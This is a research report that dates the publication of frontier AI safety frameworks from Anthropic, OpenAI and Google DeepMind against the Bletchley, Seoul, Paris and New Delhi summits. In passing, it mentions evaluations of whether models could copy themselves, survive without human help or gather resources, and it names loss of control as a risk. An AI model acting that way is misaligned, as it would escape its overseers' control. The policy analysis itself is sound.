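# Publication timing of frontier safety frameworks relative to AI summit deadlines

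## Safety frameworks, AI summits and how a publication is dated

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. "Frontier" models are those at least as capable as the best existing ones. The risks are mostly catastrophic. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework that September. By May 2025 twelve companies had one. Companies use different names for these documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy,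 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Over the same years, governments held a series of international summits on AI, and many frameworks came out within days of one. The summits may have led to the frameworks. Publication dates can help test part of that idea, but the test depends on first deciding what qualifies as a framework, which day counts as its publication, and what governments had asked for by then.

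### What a framework contains

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, divides a framework into two parts. In the first, the company sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. In the second, the company commits to protective measures for any model that reaches a threshold, and to holding the model back if those measures fall short.

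A hypothetical developer called Larkfield has a framework with one threshold, for biology. Larkfield gives forty volunteers with science degrees a written exam on how to grow a known pathogen. Half may use a search engine. The other half may also use the new model, with its safeguards switched off so that the exam measures the model's full ability. If the second group gets at least twice as many answers right as the first, the model has crossed the threshold.

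Suppose the scores are 20 per cent and 46 per cent. Larkfield then must not release the model until it has added filters that outside testers fail to get round in a week of trying. It must also move the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) to machines from which no single employee can export them. If it cannot secure the weights, it must stop developing the model.

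Real thresholds are usually less precise than Larkfield's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks, quotes Anthropic's threshold for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Neither threshold includes a number, although METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The frameworks also differ in what they cover. All twelve describe limits on how the company deploys a dangerous model, but only eight have conditions for halting development, and only seven describe testing that tries to draw out a model's full capabilities.

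*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. A publication date therefore shows that a framework exists, but it is very weak evidence that the framework constrains anybody.

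### Which documents count

A document counts as a framework in this report if METR's public index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists it as a published company policy. In December 2025 the index had twelve such entries. METR also named six companies that had promised a framework but not yet published one, and it separately listed IBM and Samsung, whose documents it did not treat as frameworks for severe risks.

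It is not always clear which documents count as safety frameworks. METR counts twelve in its comparison and, in a footnote, calls the IBM and Samsung papers "similar documents". According to METR, three of the twelve have no capability thresholds. These are from Naver, a South Korean internet company, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Cohere's framework deals with malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are mainly risks to its business customers. Pistillo's two-part definition would exclude all three frameworks, leaving nine.

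The stricter count has some merit, since a document without a threshold has nothing to trigger a response. But the question here is when companies published, and a thin document rushed out before a deadline is at least as informative about that as a thorough one. METR also built its index to help people compare and criticise the documents, so no theory about summits influenced what it included. METR is not a detached observer, though, because it introduced the concept and offers support to developers who are exploring their own frameworks. It does state that listing a document is not an endorsement.

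Companion documents have recently made the boundary harder to draw. Despite its title, Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* contains a copy of METR's index from 20 March 2026. It lists a Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published that month alongside its older policy. Such a document does not count as a company's first framework, because the company already had one.

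### The four summits

- Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November 2023: Britain hosted governments, companies and researchers to discuss the risks of frontier AI and joint action against them.
- Seoul, 21 and 22 May 2024: South Korea and Britain hosted a follow-up on AI safety, at which companies made promises of their own.
- Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025: France hosted, with India as co-chair, to set foundations and standards for AI in the public interest.
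- New Delhi, 16 to 20 February 2026: India hosted, to turn global discussions of AI into practical benefits for development.

The UK Government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* gives the dates of the Bletchley summit, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives those of the Seoul summit. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* announced the Paris summit for 10 and 11 February, but the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) describes a week-long summit that began with science days on 6 February. This report uses 10 and 11 February because heads of government and company chiefs met on those days.

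Official sources give different dates for the New Delhi summit. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing from January, lists a planned programme for 16 to 20 February, with the opening ceremony and the leaders' session on the 19th. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives 18 and 19 February in its heading. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (2026) reported an extra day, but the state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) reported on the 21st that the summit had ended the day before. The planned dates are adequate, since the disagreement could matter only for a document published that week.

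The summits' purposes also changed. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to Bletchley, listed five objectives. One was to settle what measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer, which is very nearly a description of a safety framework. In the Indian programme, safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes.

### Requests, pledges and legal duties

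Governments can press a company to publish with different degrees of force. A company that declines a request breaks no promise or law. If it voluntarily pledges to publish by a certain date and misses it, it has broken a promise and anyone can call it late, but no court will enforce the pledge. A legal duty, or mandate, makes failure to publish unlawful.

In September 2023, the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies for their safety policies but did not require them. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, says formal talks with frontier AI companies began on 4 September. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas she wanted the policies to cover. The one that resembles a safety framework is "responsible capability scaling", the government's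 name for tying safety measures to a model's capabilities. Others, such as ways of identifying AI-generated material, have little to do with frameworks. British regulation of AI had not gone beyond a white paper. When officials published their own guidance on the nine areas in October, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said the guidance did "not represent government policy that must be enacted".

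On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the UK Government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. No mandate was in force by the deadline, but companies could see one coming. Writing shortly before the Paris summit, Pistillo quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in which signatories would commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework". A company that published in February 2025 may have been responding to both the Paris deadline and the expected EU requirements, and the publication date alone is not enough to separate the two influences.

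By 2026, there were legal mandates as well as the pledge. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and European law sets its own publication terms for the companies it covers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as nonbinding, so it added no further duty.

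Any of these pressures has an effect on timing if it changes the day a company publishes a document it would have published anyway. It has an effect on existence if the company would never have written the document without it.

### Dating rules

A framework has several dates, and they can lie months apart. Suppose that Larkfield signed the Seoul pledge and then took the following steps.

| Step | Date | Position relative to Paris |
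|---|---|---|
| Promises a framework | 21 May 2024 | Almost nine months before |
| Puts a draft on its website | 7 February 2025 | Three days before it opens |
| Publishes the final text | 14 February 2025 | Three days after it closes |
| Puts the final text into effect | 1 March 2025 | Eighteen days after it closes |
| Publishes a revision | 2 September 2025 | Almost seven months after |

Larkfield published its framework just before the summit if the draft counts as publication, but just after if only the final text counts. With only about a dozen companies to study, a few such choices could determine whether publication dates appear to cluster.

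A framework's publication date is the day the public could first read it, so Larkfield's is 7 February. Outsiders can check that day, at least in principle. They can also check the day a company promised a framework, but a promise doesn't commit the company to any particular threshold or response, and many companies deliver later than they promised.

The effective date is a worse guide to when a framework was published, because it can come before or after publication. Anthropic commits to updating the public version of its policy before any change takes effect. California's law gives developers thirty days to publish a material change, so a new version could be in force for weeks before anyone outside the company sees it. Giving a text to a government in confidence does not count as publication.

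This report counts a public draft as a company's first framework, marked as a draft, and counts the final text as a revision. A company that hurries out a draft to meet a deadline has reacted to the deadline, and dating its framework by the final text would hide that reaction. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed xAI's framework among the published ones and marked it "Draft". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, dates a later version to 20 August 2025 in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), at least four and a half months after the draft. Whether a draft also keeps a company's promise to publish should be judged separately, with no automatic credit. The same rules apply to OpenAI's first framework, which was labelled "Beta".

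Each revision has its own date, which never replaces the date of the first version. This rule is needed because a company's current framework shows the date of the latest version, which may be two years later than the first.

We count days to a summit's opening day, so a document dated 7 February 2025 came out three days before the Paris summit. We use the publisher's own calendar date. When a file went up late in the evening in San Francisco, it was already the next afternoon in Seoul, so the count could be off by one day in either direction.

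### Where the dates come from

METR's index is the best single list of frameworks, but it is a poor source for their publication dates. Its 2026 version, *Published company policies*, gives only the month for older versions of Anthropic's policy. The copy at Longterm Wiki likewise gives an exact day for a company's current version but only a month for earlier ones. A month is too imprecise to show whether a framework came out before or after a two-day summit, since "February 2025" includes nine days before the Paris summit and seventeen days after it.

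The index can also miss a revision. The Future of Life Institute dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, but the March 2026 copy of the index still listed only the original, dated 3 February 2025. METR also updates the page without displaying earlier versions, so sometimes the only way to find out what it listed at a given time is to consult copies that other people saved.

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is much broader. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains it, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* includes a collection of corporate policies and commitments alongside laws and regulations. This report uses it mainly for the wording and dates of government documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* states that the archive leans towards American law, that staff collect company documents ad hoc,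 and that the stored texts are unofficial copies that may be out of date. The date fields suit legislation, marking a document as "Proposed", "Enacted" or "Defunct", and none records the day a company put a policy online.

The archive's record of the Seoul pledge, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the correct date, 21 May, but labels the pledge as proposed and not yet enacted, even though the companies had already made it. Its text is a copy from 22 September 2024 and names only the original sixteen companies. Officials added the later signatories to the official page, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, but those companies may have signed earlier.

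The best evidence for the exact day a framework was published is therefore the developer's announcement or the date on the file. METR's index can confirm the month, and if no source gives the day, only the month is known.

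## Autumn 2023: Anthropic's policy, the British request and OpenAI's beta

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks in 2023, Anthropic 43 days before the Bletchley summit opened and OpenAI 47 days after. No law required either document, and neither company had promised to publish by a particular date, so METR describes the first publications as voluntary. But Michelle Donelan asked for safety policies that September, so these two frameworks are a poor guide to what companies do without a government request.

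| Date in 2023 | Event | Days from the opening of Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | 103 before |
| 4 September | Britain opens formal talks about the summit | 58 before |
| September, day unknown | Donelan writes to AI companies | 32 to 61 before |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its policy | 43 before |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces that it is writing one | 6 before |
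| 27 October | Britain releases six companies' replies | 5 before |
| 1 and 2 November | Bletchley summit | 0 |
| 18 December | OpenAI publishes its framework, marked "Beta" | 47 after |

### What governments had asked for by early September

The White House commitments of July partly overlapped with a framework. According to Amazon, one of the seven companies that made them, they included sharing information and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The commitments did not call for capability thresholds or a plan to halt development, so a company could keep its promise to red-team a model without deciding what it would do about a bad result.

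In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) committed not to deploy a highly capable model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, "in contrast to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". It treated the White House commitments as roughly equivalent to the precautions it was already taking with its existing models.

British officials were in contact with the companies well before Donelan wrote to them. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, told MPs that three leading developers had agreed over the summer to give the government's AI taskforce access to their models. When formal talks opened on 4 September, the UK government promised "further discussions on how to operationalise risk-mitigation measures at frontier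 AI organisations". An attentive company could have guessed from this roughly what the government would ask for, but the government had not yet publicly asked anyone to publish anything.

### Anthropic's policy and the undated letter

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, effective the same day. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 is for harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic put its Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

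A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds half the time on a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but committed to defining the tests for that level before training any level 3 model. It also committed to pausing if its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements.

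Donelan's letter is harder to date. On 27 October the UK Government said that she had made her request "last month". Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also places the request in September, and refers to "your letter". Neither source gives the day, so the order of the letter and Anthropic's policy is unknown.

On the day Anthropic published its policy, a minister gave the UK Parliament a long written update on the summit, covering its objectives, the talks with companies and the taskforce's new recruits. The update does not mention a request for safety policies, which is slight evidence that the letter had not yet gone out. But ministers do not report all their correspondence to Parliament, so the omission does not settle whether the policy or the letter came first.

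Even if Donelan wrote on 1 September, the earliest possible date, Anthropic had only 18 days to respond, and the policy took much longer than that to write. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, said that as chief executive he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on it for three months and had written multiple drafts from scratch, and that one of his co-founders had spent half their time on it for three months. If that work ran up to publication, it began around 19 June, eleven weeks before the formal talks opened. So the letter did not cause Anthropic to write the policy, although it could have affected when Anthropic released it.

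Less direct British influence is harder to rule out. Clifford said only that the Prime Minister decided in "the summer" to hold a summit, so Amodei may have known about it when he began drafting. Officials may also have talked to Anthropic about safety policies before anyone made a written request.

The wording of the letter is uncertain too. Google DeepMind wrote that Donelan had asked about seven areas of safety, but the government's published list had nine, as did the request Microsoft (2023) described in its reply. The government may have added two areas later or split some of the original seven. The first section of Google DeepMind's reply is about capability scaling, so Donelan probably raised the subject in the letter, but she may not have used the wording that the government published in October.

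### What "motivated" Anthropic to publish

Anthropic described its motives in its reply to the British request. In the section on responsible capability scaling, it wrote that it was "heartened" by the British government's advocacy of the practice. It agreed that such a protocol was key to managing the risks of AI, and added that it "would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies". In the next sentence, it wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September.

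"This" could mean the British government's advocacy. The passage opens with that advocacy, and Anthropic "agrees" with the government in the second sentence. On this reading, Anthropic was acknowledging that a government had prompted it to publish. Version 1.0 of the policy offers some support for this reading. In it, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, though it named an outside research group first.

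Alternatively, "This" could refer to Anthropic's own opinion, stated in the previous sentence. On this reading, Anthropic published the policy because it thought such protocols were important and wanted its competitors to adopt them. That would explain why it made the policy public rather than keeping it internal. It also fits the September announcement, where Anthropic hoped that the policy would inspire policymakers and other companies and might start a "race to the top". Anthropic did not mention Britain in that announcement.

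The second reading is more likely. In it, "This" refers to its nearest possible antecedent, and unlike the first reading, it does not depend on what the British government was advocating by 19 September. The evidence of that advocacy is thin, since neither the objectives of 4 September nor the ministerial update of the 19th contains the phrase "responsible capability scaling" or describes the idea. Any advocacy that influenced Anthropic by then probably reached it privately, through the letter or in the talks. That is possible, but Anthropic was also writing to the host of a summit it was about to attend, so it had some reason to be generous with credit.

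On either reading, Anthropic was explaining why it published the policy. It did not write that the British government had caused it to develop one.

### ARC Evals and the origin of the idea

Anthropic was much more specific about where the idea came from. In its announcement, it credited ARC Evals, the model-testing team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, with "originating and spearheading" the general scheme for responsible scaling policies that had inspired its own approach. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had been working on the scheme with the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic also thanked the team for help with the tests for autonomous capabilities. Speaking at Bletchley to an audience that included governments, Amodei said the Alignment Research Center had "initially suggested" such policies.

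The credit Anthropic gave is better evidence than the ambiguous word "This". Anthropic named a particular group and a particular contribution on the day it published its policy, before replying to the British government. It gave the same account on three occasions.

By 19 September Christiano was also on the external advisory board of the British government's AI taskforce, and Clifford was joining the board as vice-chair. OpenAI had also given the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources.

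Anthropic's policy and Donelan's letter may have had a common cause. If Christiano and his colleagues persuaded Anthropic in June that developers should have scaling policies, and persuaded British officials of the same thing in August, the two documents would have appeared within weeks of each other even if neither had influenced the other. The surviving dates fit this explanation about as well as they fit government pressure on the company.

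### The replies of 27 October

The government released the companies' replies and its guidance on the nine areas five days before the summit. Under responsible capability scaling, a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of danger it would slow or pause its work. The government said several companies were already putting this into action.

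Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked the replies against the guidance within days. Their team of fifteen gave each company zero, one or two points for each of 42 recommended practices and converted the totals into percentages.

| Company | Position on capability scaling in October 2023 | Score on all 42 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had published a policy | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | Was exploring a framework | 75% |
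| Microsoft | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy | 75% |
| OpenAI | Was developing a policy | 74% |
| Amazon | Had not published a policy | 58% |
| Meta | Had not published a policy | 48% |

The scores cover everything from data audits to watermarks, so they are a poor guide to capability scaling in particular. The reviewers said that every company except Anthropic had yet to release its policy on capability scaling.

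Of the four companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind had the most developed plan. It was considering risk categories, each with its own precautions. Before training a new model, staff would assign it to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, they would check that it was not performing much better than expected. Afterwards, an expert committee could relax the precautions if the evidence justified doing so. The plan had the outline of a framework, but Google DeepMind called it one approach that it was "exploring" and thought current models were unlikely to need such methods. It did not publish a framework until May 2024.

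Microsoft asked the government to read its reply together with OpenAI's because Microsoft's products used OpenAI's frontier models. It also described a Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies had established in 2021. The board had to review any model that crossed certain capability thresholds before the model could be released, and it had reviewed GPT-4 in this way. OpenAI wrote that the board had some features of a responsible scaling policy, though it decided whether to release models, not whether to train them.

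The board shows that two companies were using capability thresholds two years before the first summit, so they probably didn't need a government to suggest the idea. But a private review board falls short of a framework because it gives outsiders no published commitments to hold a company to.

Amazon and Meta were further behind. The reviewers found Amazon's reply short. They praised the physical security of its data centres but marked the reply down for not mentioning risk management. Meta, which was giving its model weights away, lost most of its points on protecting weights and preventing misuse.

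MIRI, a research institute that wants an indefinite pause in progress towards smarter-than-human AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* in 2023. In it, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray separately ranked the companies' responses, and both put Meta last. Gray described Meta as "fighting the brief at several points". Soares thought none of the policies was close to adequate, including Anthropic's.

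Both men ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but the fifteen reviewers put it slightly below them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, also ranked OpenAI a clear second. The rankings differ partly because the reviewers checked replies against the government's list, and OpenAI lost points on it for not having finished its policy. Gray noted that such replies leave little to assess unless a company resists the question or gives an obviously bad answer.

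The request was very effective at getting companies to reply, but it had little visible effect on the publication of frameworks. Six companies answered within two months, and their answers came out together just before the summit. By the end of the month the UK Government had added a seventh, from the start-up Inflection. None of the first six companies published a framework with its reply. Donelan had asked companies to outline their policies in several areas, and a company could do that by describing its existing practices and plans.

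People at the time used "safety policies" for both the companies' replies to the government and their frameworks. On 9 November the government told Parliament that it had worked with leading companies and encouraged them to publish their safety policies. Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, called the outcome "an excellent development" and was pleased that even Meta had taken part. Both were right to credit the government with the replies, but neither remark is evidence that the government led any company to produce a framework.

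### From Bletchley to OpenAI's beta

The summit added no deadline for frameworks. Asked afterwards about its achievements, Clifford listed the joint declaration by 28 countries, a planned scientific report, an agreement on testing and the decision to hold two more summits. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies at the testing session, including all six that had replied in October. They agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The agreement was not binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

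In his speech on the first day, Amodei urged other companies to write policies like Anthropic's. He hoped governments would then take the best parts of each and turn them into rules for testing and auditing. OpenAI had already said it was writing such a policy.

Before the summit, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team led by Aleksander Madry. The team's tasks included writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, protective actions and an oversight structure. OpenAI set no date for the policy. The company gave more detail in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk: An Update for the UK AI Safety Summit* (OpenAI, 2023), dated 26 October.

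The copy of that update in AGORA, the policy archive, calls the planned document a "Preparedness Framework", which appears to be a later edit. When MIRI quoted the update on 31 October, the name was still "Risk-Informed Development Policy", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also used that name. The sentence MIRI quoted is otherwise the same in both versions. In it, OpenAI said it avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because a model's capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. OpenAI therefore seems to have renamed the document, and the framework it published in December is the one it had promised in October.

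The *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which OpenAI (2023) published on 18 December, tracks the same four areas that OpenAI had named in October: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The beta added four levels of risk for each, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. These thresholds were fixed in advance, which addressed the reviewers' complaint in October that OpenAI had not said whether its policy would include any.

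OpenAI promised its framework before the Bletchley summit and published it after the summit, 53 days after the promise. It announced the plan in a document it had written for the summit and described as part of its contributions to it. The summit therefore very probably affected when OpenAI announced its framework, though the publication date alone would not suggest a connection. The announcement does not show whether OpenAI would have written a framework without the summit.

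The December date has a rival explanation. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company soon reinstated him, which led to public criticism of how it was run. When the framework came out, VentureBeat reported, citing OpenAI's blog post, that it was partly an attempt to address that criticism.

OpenAI had announced its plan to write a framework weeks before the dismissal, so the dismissal cannot explain that decision. It might explain why OpenAI published in December, and why it released a version marked "Beta" instead of waiting for a finished one, since a company facing criticism of its governance has an obvious reason to show that it has rules. But the upheaval could just as easily have delayed the work.

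OpenAI created a new Safety Advisory Group to help its leadership and board make safety decisions. The group was not necessarily a response to the crisis, since OpenAI had already promised a governance structure in October. VentureBeat's account should be treated with some caution because it said that OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, had no predefined levels, when the beta defines four for every category.

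VentureBeat mentioned another possibility, that OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI's introduction to the framework lends this a little support, since it recognises other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and encourages the rest of the industry to do the same. It also calls the framework another way of meeting OpenAI's July commitments, which had no deadline and did not require a framework. The introduction does not mention Altman's dismissal, the British request or Bletchley.

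## May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes four days before Seoul

Google DeepMind published the third framework on Friday 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The summit probably influenced the date, since one of the company's leaders publicly connected the two on Monday 20 May. It is much less likely to have prompted the framework itself. The company already had a team exploring the idea when it replied to the British request in October 2023, and in February 2024 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it would soon publish work along those lines.

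### What version 1.0 contained

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets seven thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach one of the two biological levels if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. It would reach the higher of the two research levels if it could fully automate AI development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

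Google DeepMind planned to design "early warning" tests that a model would pass some time before it reached a threshold. It aimed to repeat them whenever a model's effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms in a single measure. If a model with 10 units of effective compute fails the tests, and the tests work as intended, a model would need more than 60 units to reach the threshold, so the company can build up to 60 units before testing again.

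The framework also lists five levels of security for model weights and four levels of protection against misuse, but it does not match them to the thresholds. Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan once a model passed the warning tests. If the right protections were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests.

### Evidence that Seoul affected the date

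In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the company published the framework to prepare for severe risks that existing models could not pose, and that they hoped sharing their approach would help others agree on standards. They did not mention Seoul, but this is only weak evidence that the timing was unrelated to the summit, because a company has little reason to explain its choice of date in a launch announcement.

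The news site Semafor did mention the summit that day. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the following week. He had an exclusive statement from Google DeepMind, so the company may well have told him this. But a company would probably discuss its newest safety document at any upcoming summit, so the report doesn't show that Google DeepMind chose the publication date because of Seoul.

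A company post from 20 May, the day before the summit, is better evidence. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Lue (2024) wrote that it would be important to develop shared frameworks for managing risk, and that the company had recently introduced its own "to contribute to these discussions". The framework's acknowledgements name Tom Lue as one of seven people who led the work, so he was in a position to know its purpose.

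"These discussions" could mean the general debate about managing AI risk rather than the meetings in Seoul. Lue was also writing for people interested in the summit, three days after the framework was published, so it would have been natural to present a recent document as a contribution to the event. Still, the whole post is about what this summit and later ones should achieve, and a document meant to inform a summit has to come out before it. Lue was explaining why the company had "introduced" the framework, so his remark is evidence about its publication and only weak evidence about why the company began writing it.

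The date would also be a fairly unlikely coincidence. Hassabis had spoken on 28 February of publishing "in the next few months". If Google DeepMind had chosen a weekday at random from the four months after that, the chance of it falling in the week before the summit opened would have been about 6 per cent (5 of 87 weekdays). A date just after the summit would have looked suspicious too, and including those dates roughly doubles the figure. The calculation can't distinguish the summit's influence from that of anything else happening in mid-May.

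### Whether Google had seen the pledge

Google was one of the sixteen companies that agreed to the Seoul pledge on Tuesday 21 May. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the promise to publish a framework applied only to companies that had not already done so. If Google had seen a draft of the pledge by Friday 17 May, it had an additional reason to publish that day, because it could then sign with the promise already kept. METR counted only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as having published frameworks before signing.

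Neither the government nor Google DeepMind said in its announcements that week when companies first saw a draft. Google probably had one by the 17th, because only one working day fell between publication and the summit, and sixteen companies are unlikely to have read and approved the text in that time. Google would have been among the slower ones. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and helped write the framework, described Google as "very paranoid about commitments" in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview recorded in December 2025.

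This is an inference about what Google knew, and it doesn't show how Google used that knowledge. Lue did not mention the pledge on 20 May. He suggested a plan for developing standard tests of frontier models as an early result from Seoul. He may have left out the pledge because its text was confidential, or the pledge may have had nothing to do with the framework's date.

### The "early 2025" target

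Google DeepMind aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025, when the Paris summit ended up taking place. On 20 May, Lue mentioned a French summit without giving a date. On 23 May, Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) described the next summit as due in France in early 2025.

The match is weak evidence of a link. The pledge set Paris as the deadline for publishing a framework, while Google DeepMind's target was for putting one into practice. The company's stated reason for the target was that early 2025 should be well before the risks materialised. "Early 2025" is also a vague and ordinary target for a project announced the previous May. On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 2.0 of the framework and reported that it had used the framework in evaluating models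 such as Gemini 2.0. Even if Google DeepMind did choose the target with Paris in mind, that would help explain the pace of the work after May 2024, but not why the first version came out on 17 May.

### Why Google DeepMind had a framework to publish

The best evidence on this question is what Hassabis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February. The interviewer asked whether he planned to put out a framework "like the other two major AI labs have", under which the company would stop developing or releasing a model that had certain capabilities but lacked certain safeguards. Hassabis said yes, adding that the company already had such arrangements "implicitly" in its internal safety councils and that it was time to talk about them more publicly. He expected to publish a series of blog posts and technical papers over the year, some of them within months.

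That was 83 days before the Seoul summit. Hassabis praised the Bletchley summit but did not mention the coming one. His answer was less specific than a promise to publish a particular document, but it is strong evidence that Google DeepMind would have had a framework even without Seoul.

British influence is harder to rule out if it includes the 2023 request, because Google DeepMind's reply did not say when its team had started exploring frameworks. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind also adopted the British term "responsible capability scaling" for its general approach. A footnote to the term links to the government's 2023 guidance, followed by pages from METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The guidance therefore probably affected how Google DeepMind described its framework, and perhaps the framework's content. It was over six months old by May 2024, so it does not explain the publication date.

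The same footnote is evidence that competitors influenced Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks by the end of 2023, and the podcast question shows that people outside Google DeepMind had begun to notice that it had not. This gave the company a reason to publish, but not in any particular month. Google DeepMind also thanked METR for its expertise on capability scaling, as Anthropic had thanked the same group under its earlier name, so METR had some part in at least two of the first three frameworks.

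The company's own research was another cause. In about March 2024, its safety staff published a paper describing a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which they had tried on the company's models. The paper also described ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and included forecasts of future capabilities. An early warning system needs such methods. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at the company, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that his team's work on evaluation and risk management "also led to" the framework. The research helps explain why the company was able to publish a framework in the spring of 2024 and would have struggled to do so the previous autumn, but the company could have published just as easily in April or June.

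### SB 1047 and the new models

Albergotti suggested a connection with SB 1047, a Californian bill sponsored by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have required AI companies to evaluate the dangers of a model before training it. Companies cannot test a model that does not exist yet, but Google DeepMind's warning tests offered a partial solution, because a result on one model was supposed to show whether a model with up to six times the effective compute could be dangerous. Albergotti wrote that this was the first framework he had seen that might make compliance possible, though he doubted whether the technology was ready.

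He suggested that the framework might be useful if the bill passed, but did not report that Google DeepMind had written or published it for that purpose. Dragan and colleagues did not mention California. Albergotti was still calling the bill new in May 2024, seven months after Google DeepMind had described its team's work on frameworks, so the bill is a poor explanation for why that work began. It could have affected the publication date, since a company facing regulation may want to show legislators that it is already acting, or to circulate its preferred method before they settle on another. But no statement from the company supports this, whereas Lue's post does support a link with Seoul.

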